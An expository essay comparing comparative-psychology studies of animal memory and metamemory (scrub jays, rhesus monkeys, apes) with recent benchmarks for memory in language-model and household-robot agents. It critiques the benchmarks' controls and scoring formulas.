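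The jay could also pass without remembering the event. Seeing five mealworms go under a cup with a blue shape might make the shape attractive, and the jay could approach it ten minutes later for that reason alone. To test this, an experimenter could hide worms under the blue cup and nuts under a yellow one while the jay watches, then let it eat its fill of one food. A jay that remembered which food went where should choose the cup hiding the other food.

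### A memory store modelled on scrub jays

What-where-when tests and unexpected questions measure different things. Davies and Clayton note that people who do well on one test of episodic-like memory do not necessarily do well on another, so an agent needs both kinds of test.

Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, built ScrubJay-MEM, a memory store for language-model agents that takes its design from the jays. The agents work with text, not in a physical space. Each record includes its content, the task during which the agent stored it, the time, and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When the agent needs something, the system ranks records partly by relevance and partly by how useful they are likely to be now:

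usefulness = starting value × e^(−perishability × age ÷ horizon)

Perishability runs from near 0 for lasting facts to 1 for fleeting ones, and the horizon is roughly how long the record should stay useful. If a record of where someone is sitting today has a perishability of 0.9 and a horizon of two sessions, its usefulness after ten sessions is e^(−4.5), or about 1% of its starting value. A record of the person's occupation, with a perishability of 0.05 and a horizon of 100 sessions, keeps more than 99% of its usefulness over the same ten sessions.

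To test the system, Bhandari and colleagues created the Temporal Generalization Test, which has 1,320 questions about invented people. Some facts expire quickly and others last. The questions come after five ranges of delay, from under one session to 60. Two of these are "held out", which means that nobody may use them to adjust a system. The idea comes from the finding that jays can apply what they know about decay to delays they have not experienced. The main score, the generalization gap, compares one held-out delay with the delays on either side:

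gap = accuracy at short delay + accuracy at long delay − 2 × accuracy at medium delay

ScrubJay-MEM had a gap of +0.108. When Bhandari and colleagues removed the decay that depended on the type of memory, the gap shrank to +0.019. They treat a positive gap as a sign of good generalization and conclude that type-specific decay is necessary for it.

But the formula implies the opposite. If accuracy is 40% at the short delay, 36% at the long delay and 30% at the held-out medium delay, the gap is +0.16. A positive gap means the system did worse at the held-out delay than its accuracy at the other two would suggest. Bhandari and colleagues describe a smooth curve for ScrubJay-MEM and dips for its competitors, so perhaps they printed the formula with the wrong sign, but if the formula is right, their results show the opposite of what they conclude.

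The result is weak even under their interpretation. Random answers scored +0.071, and a language model with no access to the memories scored highest, at +0.181. There were only 240 to 300 questions at each delay, so chance alone would typically move the gap by around 0.07, most of the difference they found. The system also correctly judged whether a fact was out of date 82.3% of the time both with and without decay.

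A simpler system did much better overall. It searched the records and gave them to a language model, along with their ages and some advice about which kinds of fact expire. It got both the fact and whether it was still valid right 67.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% for ScrubJay-MEM. ScrubJay-MEM was at a disadvantage because it returned the best-matching record instead of having a language model write an answer. But the comparison shows that a good language model can often work out what has expired when given each record's age.

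### Could an agent learn what perishes?

The jays had to discover that worms rot, whereas ScrubJay-MEM gets its decay rates from a language model, which is prompted to classify each record and estimate how long it will last. If that fails, the system uses keywords, so a record containing "today" gets a perishability of 0.9. Held-out delays are therefore a weaker test of the system than of the jays, because the system didn't learn its rates from the other delays.

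The system can revise its rates when new information arrives, a little like jays that find food rotten sooner than expected. The benchmark doesn't test this ability separately, though.

An experimenter could adapt the design of the Degrade and Replenish groups to test whether an agent learns about decay from experience. A household robot has already learned from its training text that fish goes bad, so the experiment needs something unfamiliar, such as two invented types of battery, a blue one and a less powerful white one. One copy of the robot would repeatedly find that the blue batteries had gone flat after three days, while another copy would always find them charged. Both copies would then store a blue and a white battery in different drawers and later have to fetch one for a torch.

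If the first copy alone switched to the white battery after three days, experience must have made the difference. The experimenter should score the first drawer the robot opens and remove both batteries before the test so that the robot can't check their charge. Storing the batteries in the same session, in varying order, would prevent the robot from succeeding by choosing the more recent record.

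### Asking the robot after the event

Robots face unexpected questions in ordinary use, because the people they work for often ask about things that seemed unimportant at the time. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a benchmark, MeMoREval, with 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic.

Each task starts with an experience phase, in which the robot follows a fixed tour and sees certain events, such as someone putting a mug in a cabinet. Its memory system records what it observes with no information about the later request. In the request phase, the model starts with an empty context and is asked either to answer a question, such as which room a bag is in, or to write a plan to fetch something. The robot then carries out the whole plan without sending new observations to the model, so the model can't make up for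 a missing memory by having the robot open every cabinet.

Wang and colleagues compared different records of the same experience. The table gives average results for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, mostly across five memory systems.

| What the model could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 6% (3 of 53) |
| Text notes | 39% |
| Text notes and long descriptions of the images | 60% |
| Text notes and the camera images | 70% |
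| Text notes, images and maps of where objects were | 75% |
| A written list of the necessary facts | 100% |

The first and last rows are the controls. A model without memory could rarely succeed by guessing, and a model that had the facts could always use them. The failures in the rows between them therefore come from what the robot recorded, or from how well the model found and interpreted those records.

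Keeping images helped most when the request depended on appearance, such as fetching the orange mug from among several similar ones. The model solved 73% of these tasks with images and 55% with long descriptions. Whoever writes a description doesn't yet know the request and may leave out the mug's colour, but the model can still check the colour in an image. However, another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, did slightly better with long descriptions than with images.

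MeMoREval's requests are unexpected in roughly the same way as the Eurasian jays' test. The memory system is told that a request will come and is given instructions about what to remember, but it isn't told which detail will matter. None of the seven task categories is about *when* something happened, so the benchmark mainly tests memory for what and where.

### Why recording everything passes the test

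A robot that keeps every camera image can answer an unexpected question about anything it saw clearly. Its camera records visible details, such as the mug's colour, whether or not they matter, so the model only has to look back at the right image, as in the delay tests. Answering this way is useful, but it doesn't show that the robot can pick out what is worth remembering.

The test becomes more informative when the robot can't keep or use everything. MeMoREval mostly measures the cost of running the models. Storing every image added nothing to this cost during recording, whereas writing long descriptions raised it from $9.30 to $12.09 per thousand steps. The measure doesn't include storage space, but a robot that works for months may run out of it.

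Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which the memory system chose which images to keep. It made these choices from text about the scene, without seeing the images.

| Memory system | Images kept | Solved with text only | Solved with chosen images | Solved with all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 8% | 38% | 46% | 63% |
| Mem0 | 25% | 36% | 58% | 66% |
| ObsMem | 49% | 36% | 63% | 67% |
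| A-MEM | 55% | 36% | 62% | 72% |

Every system did worse than when it kept everything, but Mem0 kept only a quarter of the images and still got almost three-quarters of the benefit. It may have selected useful images, or the images may have overlapped so much that almost any quarter would have worked about as well. To find out, an experimenter could give another copy of the robot the same number of images chosen at random. Mem0 would have to do clearly better than that copy to show that it selects images well.

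A limit on what the model can read has a different effect. Wang and colleagues joined the experiences from 10 or 11 tasks into one long history and made all the requests at the end. The success rate of one memory system, which kept a simple running transcript and every image, fell from 68% on the separate tasks to 28% on the long histories. All the images were still in storage, but the model could read only the latest 20,000 characters of the transcript, so it couldn't see the earlier text it needed to find the right images. A-MEM, which organises its notes differently, scored 72% on the separate tasks and 71% on the long histories.

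The experimenter could set the household robot a limit of 50 images for a whole morning's work and announce it before the robot starts. The robot might spend the morning putting away tools. In the afternoon, some requests would be about the tools and others about things it had passed, such as the colour of an umbrella in the hall. If the robot does well on the tools and no better than the random selection on the umbrella, it is good at keeping what its current job requires but not incidental details.

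The experimenter can restore the robot's memory to its state at noon before each request, so it can't use an earlier question to anticipate a later one. But if the robot's developers have adjusted its instructions or training to do well on questions about umbrellas, those questions are no longer unexpected, even if the robot has no record of anyone asking them. The experimenter therefore needs some requests that the developers have never seen.

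## Replacing outdated information during long household tasks

Suppose the household robot sees someone put the drill in the left-hand cupboard at nine o'clock and someone else move it to the right-hand cupboard at eleven. If the robot remembers both events, it has two accurate records of where the drill was, but only the later one will help it fetch the drill at noon. If it remembers the earlier event better, it will go to the wrong cupboard.

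Updating therefore takes more than retaining. The robot has to recognise that both records concern the same drill, work out which is more recent, and act on that one. The earlier record is now a stale memory, which means it was correct when the robot made it but a change has since overtaken it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* lists invalidating stale records separately from correcting mistaken beliefs. Nothing in a stale record looks wrong, and deleting it isn't always the answer, because someone may ask where the drill was at nine. (The A-not-B error in infants looks similar, but probably has a different cause.)

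To test updating, experimenters build a four-part history. The agent sees an object in one place, does something unrelated, sees the object move, and then does something else unrelated. It then gets a request that it can carry out only by using the object's latest location. The second unrelated activity keeps the move from being the last thing the agent saw before the request.

### EmbodiedMemory-Bench

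*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named eMEM-Bench, contains 2,554 episodes in simulated homes. The agent receives a recorded history, typically about 80 steps long, with around 50 steps between the decisive event and the request. It then has up to eight actions to carry out the request. The episodes come in four families.

| Family | What happens in the history | What the agent must do later | Episodes |
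|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | An object comes into view during other work | Find the object | 1,036 |
| Dynamic tracking | An object moves or changes state | Act on its latest state | 1,052 |
| Interaction failure | An action fails, for instance because a drawer is locked | Use a different drawer | 263 |
| Experience generalization | Someone corrects where the robot puts several related objects | Put a new object where the corrections imply | 203 |

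An episode counts as a success only if the simulated home ends up in the required state, so no language model has to grade the answers. The overall score is the average of the four families' success rates, so the two small families count as much as the large ones.

Liang and colleagues tested 16 models and also gave one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, several memory systems. These are some of the success rates, in per cent.

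| Model | Overall | Passive observation | Dynamic tracking | Interaction failure | Experience generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64.2 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.3 | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with TeleMem | 37.8 | 49.9 | 72.0 | 4.2 | 25.1 |
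| GPT-5.4-mini with Embodied-Memorizer | 58.9 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 44.1 | 62.1 |

Gemini-3-Flash was the best model overall, but dynamic tracking was its weakest task family, as it was for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini did much better at tracking than those three models when it used a memory system called TeleMem, although TeleMem barely changed its overall score and made it worse at every other task family. An agent can therefore be good at updating locations and still fail to take into account that a drawer is locked.

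Liang and colleagues designed Embodied-Memorizer, which helped in all four families. It keeps a graph of where things are, in which a new location replaces the old one, and a separate log of past events. When the researchers switched off the graph, tracking fell from 58.1% to 46.1%.

Gemini-3-Flash came out in 2025, so these scores may be a poor guide to how the newest models perform. General models went from chance to nearly perfect on the shell-game videos within about seven months.

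### What the error recurrence rate counts

An episode can fail because the agent went to the old location, or only because it ran out of actions. Liang and colleagues therefore also report an error recurrence rate, which is meant to show how often an agent acts on stale or refuted information. For each family, the rate is the share of episodes in which the agent makes at least one avoidable error of a specified kind, even if it recovers and succeeds. In dynamic tracking, the rate was 34.9% for Gemini-3-Flash and 63.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

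These figures overstate how often the agents used stale information. In dynamic tracking, the rule counts a visit to the object's old location, but it also counts a visit to most other wrong places if the agent goes there before the right one, so an agent that had forgotten everything and searched at random would also have a high rate. The rule can also miss uses of stale information, because it ignores visits to the wrong piece of furniture if it is the same type as the right one. For example, if a book moved from one shelf to another, the rule might not count an agent's return to the old shelf.

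For interaction failure, the definition counts only actions that the simulator carries out successfully. This seems to exclude the most obvious way to repeat the error, which is trying to open a drawer that is still locked.

It would be more informative to compare how often the agent first went to the object's old location with how often it went to places that had never held the object. If most of its errors were visits to the old location, that would be good evidence of an outdated memory.

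Liang and colleagues sampled 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failed episodes, 100 from each family, and found that 61.3% began when the model acted on something that its own history contradicted, such as an outdated location. These errors were the most common kind in every family except interaction failure, where the model more often had the relevant information but misinterpreted it. Because the sample gives each family equal weight, 61.3% is not the share among all of the model's failures. The model's input included the full text of its history, so it failed to use a record that was still available to it.

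### Taking the history away

The best controls in EmbodiedMemory-Bench change the history and keep the request the same. Liang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 800 episodes, 200 from each family, under four conditions.

| What the model received | Passive observation (%) | Dynamic tracking (%) | Interaction failure (%) | Experience generalization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text history | 58.0 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 41.0 |
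| No history | 8.0 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 5.5 |
| The history with the decisive record replaced | 11.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| Only the decisive fact | 85.0 | 85.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |

When the researchers replaced the decisive record with a neutral one of similar length, the model's success rate fell steeply in passive observation and by nearly half in dynamic tracking. This is strong evidence that the model was using information from earlier events.

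On the interaction failure tasks, however, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded just as often without the history, so its 19% success rate is no evidence that it remembered which drawer was locked. Even when told the decisive fact, it succeeded less than half the time. These tasks need about six correct actions and allow at most eight, while passive observation and dynamic tracking need three, so many of the failures probably had little to do with memory.

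A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, shows a similar problem in dynamic tracking. It succeeded 23.5% of the time with the full history, 23.0% with the decisive record replaced, and only 8.5% with no history. It therefore used something in the history, but apparently not the decisive record. Liang and colleagues conclude that success on their benchmark requires memory, which is true of the averages but not of every family and model.

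The last row of the table helps separate trouble with updating from trouble with acting. Given only the decisive fact, GPT-5.4-mini did equally well at passive observation and dynamic tracking, so the requests were about equally hard to carry out. With the full history, it did about twice as well at passive observation, where the object had only been in view, as at dynamic tracking, where the object had changed. This is probably because the model had trouble choosing the later state over the earlier one. But the episodes used different objects and events, so the comparison is only suggestive.

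Liang and colleagues ran these controls only on GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini-3-Flash might be better at guessing without a history, so it isn't possible to say how much of its 53.9% depended on memory.

### Did the model see the change?

Before concluding that an animal has forgotten where food is, a comparative psychologist would check that it saw someone hide the food. The same check is necessary here, because the standard version of EmbodiedMemory-Bench gives models only the current image and a text version of the full history. The text lists each action and its result, with some notes on what was visible. If the notes omit a detail that the camera recorded, the model can't have forgotten that detail, because the model never received it.

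Missing images can't explain all of the results. Replacing a single text record cut GPT-5.4-mini's passive observation score from 58% to 11%, so the text must have contained the answer in many of the episodes the model solved. We don't know whether the text contained enough information in the episodes it failed.

Liang and colleagues gave the same model as many past images as would fit. Its average success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%. The rate fell from 58.0% to 40.0% on passive observation, which should have benefited most from images, and from 28.5% to 21.0% on dynamic tracking. The images made the input about five times as long.

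This shows that adding many images makes GPT-5.4-mini perform worse, but it doesn't show that the missing images were unimportant. When the images did not all fit, the researchers sampled them evenly across the history, so the decisive image might have been left out, or the model might not have picked it out from the others. In MeMoREval, where the model could look up particular images, adding images to text notes nearly doubled the success rate. A better test would add only the image from the decisive step on some trials, and only an irrelevant image from the same room on others. If the decisive image helped and the irrelevant one did not, some of the original failures were due to missing input.

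Even a model that receives the right image may misread it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. The five best models made few errors, answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Models make many more errors on harder images. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while people averaged 96%.

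*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures on visual reasoning tasks by cause. Errors in perception caused 53% of them, and wrong inferences about things that were not visible, such as past events or objects behind an obstacle, caused 41%. Only 5% were failures to reason from facts that the model had got right. None of these three tests involves a long household history, so they can't show what caused a particular tracking failure. But their results are a reason not to assume that a current model saw the change and then forgot it.

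### Separating perception from memory

In *SpaMEM*, Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested perception and memory on the same sequences of events. They simulated 1,000 houses in which objects appear, move and disappear, and tested open models from three families at three levels. At the first level, the model lists the objects in a single observation. At the second, it also gets a perfect text summary of everything that has happened. At the third, it gets only the images, in order.

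The score combines how many of the listed objects were there with how many of the objects there were listed, and a perfect list scores 1. InternVL3, the best model at the first level, scored 0.36 there, about 0.90 with the text summary, and 0.13 with images alone. InternVL3 missed or misidentified most objects even when it had nothing to remember, so poor perception could account for much of the drop from 0.90 to 0.13, which Liao and colleagues interpret as a collapse of visual memory.

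The models were much better at reporting which objects were present than at reconstructing how they had got there. Liao and colleagues also asked for the sequence of containers that an object had been in. With images alone, every model scored zero. Even with the perfect text summary, which ruled out perception as the cause of failure, no model scored above 0.20 out of 1.

One apparently good result may come from a shortcut. All eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.62 when they had to say from the images what had just been removed. Their scores also varied from step to step about as much as if every answer had earned either 0 or 1. A program that always answered "nothing" would produce this pattern if nothing had been removed at about 60% of the steps. Running one would show whether the models had detected any removals at all.

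### Keeping a memory that doesn't help

Another control is to let an agent keep its memory between tasks, then reset the memory and run the same tasks again. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (Cai, Janga and colleagues, 2026) did this with four systems that explore a building to answer questions such as what colour a mug is. Most buildings had 10 to 13 questions.

| System | What it keeps | Correct after a reset (%) | Correct with memory kept (%) |
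|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | A floor map of where it has been | 43.8 | 46.5 |
| MemoryEQA | Separate images with descriptions and positions | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| UniNavid | The network's internal state | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| 3D-Mem | Images tied to a 3D map | 25.5 | 58.8 |

Three of the four systems gained less than three percentage points from keeping their memories. ExploreEQA's map, for example, records where the system has been but not what it saw there. An experimenter who tested these systems only with their memories intact might have credited memory for successes it barely contributed to.

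Cai and colleagues conclude that agents need memories tied to a 3D map. 3D-Mem's gain was large, but it started from a very low score, and even with its memory it did slightly worse than MemoryEQA did after a reset. After a reset, 3D-Mem travelled only 5.6 metres per question, compared with MemoryEQA's 43.6. It probably saw too little of the building during a single question to answer it, so keeping earlier observations helped a lot. MemoryEQA explored so much for each question that it had less to gain.

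On a four-legged robot, 3D-Mem improved from 20% to 40% and MemoryEQA from 40% to 47%, while ExploreEQA fell from 33% to 26%. Each system was tested on about 15 questions per condition, so the changes for MemoryEQA and ExploreEQA amount to one question each.

The questions were about things that stayed the same, so old observations could clutter these systems' memories but not become outdated. Even if keeping its memory helps a system in this test, it might hurt the system in a house where people move things.

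### Several days in one household

A household robot will have to handle changes over days and answer questions about earlier states as well as current ones. For *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) generated multi-day records of simulated households, including conversations, the actions of people and robots, and changes to objects and devices. They wrote 310 questions and 21 planning tasks. The memory systems received the events as structured records instead of camera images, which removed most of the difficulty of perception.

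In one example, Bob's weekend coffee routine is set for 08:30. Late one night he sets the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot changes it to 07:00 before he gets up. The question is what time Bob set by mistake and what time the robot changed it to. A memory system called Mem0 answered 08:30 and 07:00. The second time was correct, but for the first it gave the time of the weekend routine instead of the mistaken 04:00. A system that stored only the latest setting could not have answered the full question.

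Zhang and colleagues' own system, ObsMem, keeps the current state and a dated history of earlier ones, and labels how reliable each state is. All the systems passed at most five records to the same language model, which wrote the answers. Another model marked the answers and agreed with the majority of human markers on 87.5% of a sample.

| Memory system | Answer score (0 to 1) | Found a relevant session (%) | Necessary events found (%) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
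|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 88 | 54 | 0.684 |
| A-mem | 0.575 | 84 | 36 | 0.542 |
| Mem0 | 0.554 | 82 | 38 | 0.526 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 81 | 24 | 0.481 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 45 | 9 | 0.337 |

The two middle columns explain many of the errors. Most systems usually found part of the right day but missed most of the specific events they needed. Missing these events is particularly harmful for updating, because one session may contain both the old state and the change that replaced it.

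ObsMem's lead is only partly due to its trail of states. On a subset of 62 questions, its score fell from 0.699 to 0.597 when it could not look up states, but to 0.435 without the language model that chooses which records to pass on. ObsMem also suits WorldLines unusually well because the records supply the labels it relies on, for each object and for who saw each event. In MeMoREval, where systems had to work from what a robot recorded, ObsMem did no better than A-mem or Mem0 with text notes alone.

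The planning tasks required an average of 7.6 actions and about three remembered facts each. The scores measure whether a plan fits those facts and could work, whereas EmbodiedMemory-Bench checks the result of carrying out the actions. With only 21 tasks, small differences in score between systems could easily be due to chance.

The main results also don't show how often a system reported an outdated state as current. They include five memory systems but no model without memory, so we can't tell how many questions a model could answer by guessing. For example, someone who knows nothing about Bob might well guess that he has his weekday coffee at 07:00.

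### Guesses about where things belong

In any household test, an agent might succeed by guessing from where objects usually are instead of remembering. In EmbodiedMemory-Bench, a countertop was the correct type of location in 24% of the dynamic-tracking episodes. GPT-5.4-mini scored a similar 25.8% on the whole task family, but only 11.5% without a history, so it was not very good at guessing. Always searching countertops couldn't explain Gemini-3-Flash's 53.9% either, although guesses tailored to each object might do better.

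Liao and colleagues argue that moving objects around in SpaMEM prevents models from relying on such guesses. But the language model that chose where to put the objects was instructed to avoid illogical places. Many objects may therefore have moved from one sensible place to another, where a model with general knowledge might look anyway. SpaMEM would need trials like the one with the drill among the bed linen to rule this out.

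### Trials in which nothing changes

In dynamic tracking, the object always changes, so an agent could do well by assuming that anything someone touches has moved. SpaMEM includes objects that stay put, but it doesn't pair each change with a nearly identical history in which the same object ends up where it started. These matched no-change trials are as important here as in the hiding experiments.

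A text history creates another shortcut. Liang and colleagues removed unrelated activity involving the important objects. This keeps that activity from revealing or changing the answer, but it also means that the last place mentioned with an object will usually be the right one. A program could succeed by searching the text for the last mention of "drill", without keeping any record of the world state.

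Three versions of the drill's morning would distinguish these rules from updating. In all of them, the drill starts on the left.

| What guides the robot | Someone moves the drill to the right | Someone takes the drill out, then puts it back on the left | Someone moves it to the right, and later says it used to be on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest state | Right | Left | Right |
| The first place it saw the drill | Left | Left | Left |
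| An assumption that anything handled has moved | Right | Right | Right |
| The last place mentioned with the drill | Right | Left | Left |

The experimenter should use each version equally often and keep the earlier controls for side preference and for finding the drill by searching. A second copy of the robot should get the same requests with its memory of the morning deleted. A third should get a note giving the drill's current location, to check that it can carry out the request.

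Passing all these trials shows only that a robot can choose the latest state when its history includes the change. If someone moves the drill while the robot is upstairs, the robot's most recent record will show the drill in the wrong cupboard. To avoid relying on that record, the robot would need to account for the possibility that the drill has moved since it last looked.

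## Knowing when a memory cannot be trusted

A robot that has been upstairs for a while should check that the drill is still in the cupboard before telling anyone where it is. To know when to check, the robot needs metamemory, which is sensitivity to whether it has a memory of something and whether that memory is reliable.

The robot's memory of the drill could be missing or stale. Animal experiments deal mostly with missing memories.

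### Letting a monkey skip the test

In an ordinary memory test, a monkey that has forgotten can only guess. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys skip the test instead. The monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four, which is a form of matching to sample. At the end of the delay, before the four pictures appeared, the monkey could choose between two icons. One started the test, which earned a favourite food if the monkey answered correctly. The other skipped the test and always earned a food the monkey liked less. Templer (2009) reports in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* that the monkeys had this choice on two-thirds of trials and had to take the test on the rest.

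Suppose a monkey remembers the picture perfectly on half the trials and guesses on the other half. Its accuracy when it has to take the test is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

If an agent declines tests exactly when it has forgotten the picture, it scores 100% on the tests it chooses to take. If it declines at random, its accuracy on those tests stays at 62.5% however often it declines, because they contain the same mix of remembered and forgotten pictures as the tests it is forced to take.

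The monkey's best choice depends on the rewards. In a recent version of the task, described in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025) gave one pellet for declining and two for a correct answer. With these rewards, our imaginary monkey would do the following on trials where it has a choice.

| When the monkey declines | Correct on chosen tests | Pellets per trial |
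|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| On a random half of trials | 62.5% | 1.13 |
| On 80% of forgotten trials and 20% of remembered ones | 85% | 1.35 |
| Exactly when it has forgotten | 100% | 1.50 |

A guess earns half a pellet on average, so a monkey that has forgotten should decline. But if a correct answer earned five pellets, a guess would earn 1.25 on average, and even a monkey with perfect metamemory should take every test. Its accuracy would be the same on chosen and forced tests, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it didn't know when it had forgotten.

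The test also has to be hard enough. If the monkey remembers a fraction m of the pictures, metamemory can raise its accuracy by at most 0.75 × (1 − m). The maximum gain is 37.5 percentage points when it remembers half the pictures, but only 7.5 when it remembers 90%. Nasrini and colleagues therefore adjusted the delay for each monkey during training. They added four seconds after a session with more than 70% correct and subtracted two seconds after one with less than 45% correct.

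Hampton's monkeys were significantly more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take. Crystal (2019) shows data from one monkey whose advantage on chosen tests grew as the tests got harder, as the formula predicts for an animal that knows when it has forgotten.

Hampton also included occasional trials on which no picture appeared before the delay. The monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the great majority of these tests. They also declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

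### Other reasons to decline

Eight years later, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton discussed how to interpret such results and distinguished private from public grounds for confidence. To say whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, so your grounds are private. If a psychologist is asked whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, they can say yes without remembering anything in particular. Those grounds are public, because a friend could have predicted the answer just as well. An animal that declines a test on public grounds is behaving sensibly, but it isn't necessarily monitoring its memory.

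The first of Hampton's three rival explanations is that the animal has learned which observable conditions usually lead to failure. In the earliest study of this kind, published in 1995, a dolphin pressed one of two paddles to report whether a tone was at 2,100 hertz or below it, or a third to swap the trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest. It may have felt unsure, but it may also have learned that tones in that range seldom led to a reward. Hampton suggested moving the whole test to a new range, such as 2,200 to 3,100 hertz. A dolphin that responds to its own uncertainty should immediately start declining the new hard tones, while one that has learned about particular tones would have to learn again which ones to decline.

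The second is hesitation. Animals that don't know the answer often look back and forth between the options, and they could learn to decline whenever they have been slow. Asking them to decide before the options appear removes this cue. The third is response competition, which arises when the options to decline and to answer are available at the same time. If no answer attracts the animal strongly, it may decline by default. Offering the option to decline before or after the test, but not during it, prevents this.

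| Study | Learned cues | Hesitation | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys recalling lists of shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys betting on answers they had just given | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Rats judging durations, with the choice before the test | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
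| Hampton's monkeys in 2001 | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Hampton judged his own experiment against other people's, but his reasons are easy to check. The monkeys saw new pictures every day, so they couldn't have learned which pictures to avoid. They also chose whether to take the test before the four pictures appeared. He still drew his conclusion tentatively. A monkey might, for instance, decline the test when it notices that it is distracted. The trials without a picture count against this, because an alert monkey should have accepted those tests too, unless seeing a picture is what makes it alert.

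Those trials have their own weakness, because a missing picture is unusual and a monkey might take the guaranteed food whenever something seems odd. But this can't explain why the monkeys did better on chosen tests in ordinary trials, where nothing was missing. The two results together are therefore much stronger evidence than either alone.

Templer tested six monkeys in a setting closer to foraging, with food hidden in one of four places. These monkeys too were more accurate when they could decline the test. They declined more often after two changes that weakened their memory and less often after one that strengthened it. However, they were offered the option to decline at the same time as the hiding places, so response competition could again explain their choices.

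Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020) were much more confident about rhesus monkeys in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*. They found the evidence weak for pigeons and dogs, and limited but fairly strong for rats. Capuchin monkeys are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to behave as though they monitor their memory, even in the same tests.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, can monitor some of their own cognitive processes. But they note that people may also use external cues to judge what they know, so tests that exclude every such cue may be unfair to animals. Some philosophers object that an animal could decline a memory test because it feels anxious, without being aware that it has forgotten. This objection matters for what monkeys understand about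 themselves, but an agent that reliably stops to check would be useful under either explanation.

### Looking before choosing

An animal that doesn't know something can also look for the answer. In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter put food in one of several opaque tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and children choose one. On some trials the subjects saw where the food went, and on others a barrier blocked their view. Subjects could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, and they did this more often when they had not seen the food go in.

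An ape could produce this pattern by searching until it sees food, without knowing that it is ignorant. If it watched the food being hidden, it has already seen the food and can stop. Two findings reviewed by Subias and colleagues count against this explanation. Apes that could use sound to find food looked less often when the experimenter shook the right tube and made the food rattle. When looking took more effort, apes largely stopped looking if they had seen the food hidden, but kept looking if they had not.

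Response competition is harder to exclude, because an ape that knows where the food is may grab the tube before looking. If so, more attractive food should make it grab sooner and look less. In the one published ape study to test this, apes that already knew where the food was looked more when the food was better. This suggests they were double-checking when more was at stake, although Subias and colleagues caution that apes may just enjoy looking at good food.

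The food in these tests stays where the ape saw it go, so an ape that watched the hiding has no need to look again. For a household robot, the more important case is an object that may have moved. To test this with apes, an experimenter could hide the food in full view, then put a screen in front of the hiding place and reach behind it for a few seconds, moving the food on only some trials. An ape that allows for unseen changes should look again whether or not the food was moved. On matched control trials, the experimenter would reach behind a screen that covered only empty space.

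Chimpanzees reconsider a choice when they see conflicting evidence. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues showed them two boxes of food through windows and let them choose the larger portion. The researchers then turned the boxes to reveal a second view through lenses that changed the apparent sizes. When the second view conflicted with their first choice, chimpanzees and five-year-old children looked in from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not.

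### Giving a robot the same choices

An agent could decline a task, look again, or say that its observations don't determine the answer. Declining is enough when the agent has lost a record. The last response is a stronger claim, because it means that the agent couldn't know the answer even if it remembered every observation perfectly.

Suppose someone asks the household robot where the drill is, and the robot can answer immediately or go and look. It should look when:

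chance that the record is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of looking

If looking takes two minutes and a wrong answer wastes twenty, the robot should look whenever the chance of being wrong is above 10%. A robot that never looks may have judged correctly that looking isn't worth the time, so the experimenter needs to vary both how long looking takes and how much time a wrong answer wastes. The experimenter also needs to use several different histories.

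| What the robot observed | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The drill went into the left-hand cupboard, and the robot has watched the doors since | Answer without looking |
| The same, but someone came in and the robot saw them touch neither cupboard | Answer without looking |
| The drill went into the left-hand cupboard, then the robot left while someone tidied the room | Look |
| It never saw where the drill went | Look |
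| Either of the last two, but the utility room is now locked | Say that the history does not settle it |

A robot that always looks would do well on the third and fourth histories but waste time on the first two. The second history also helps detect a robot that looks whenever its records mention another person.

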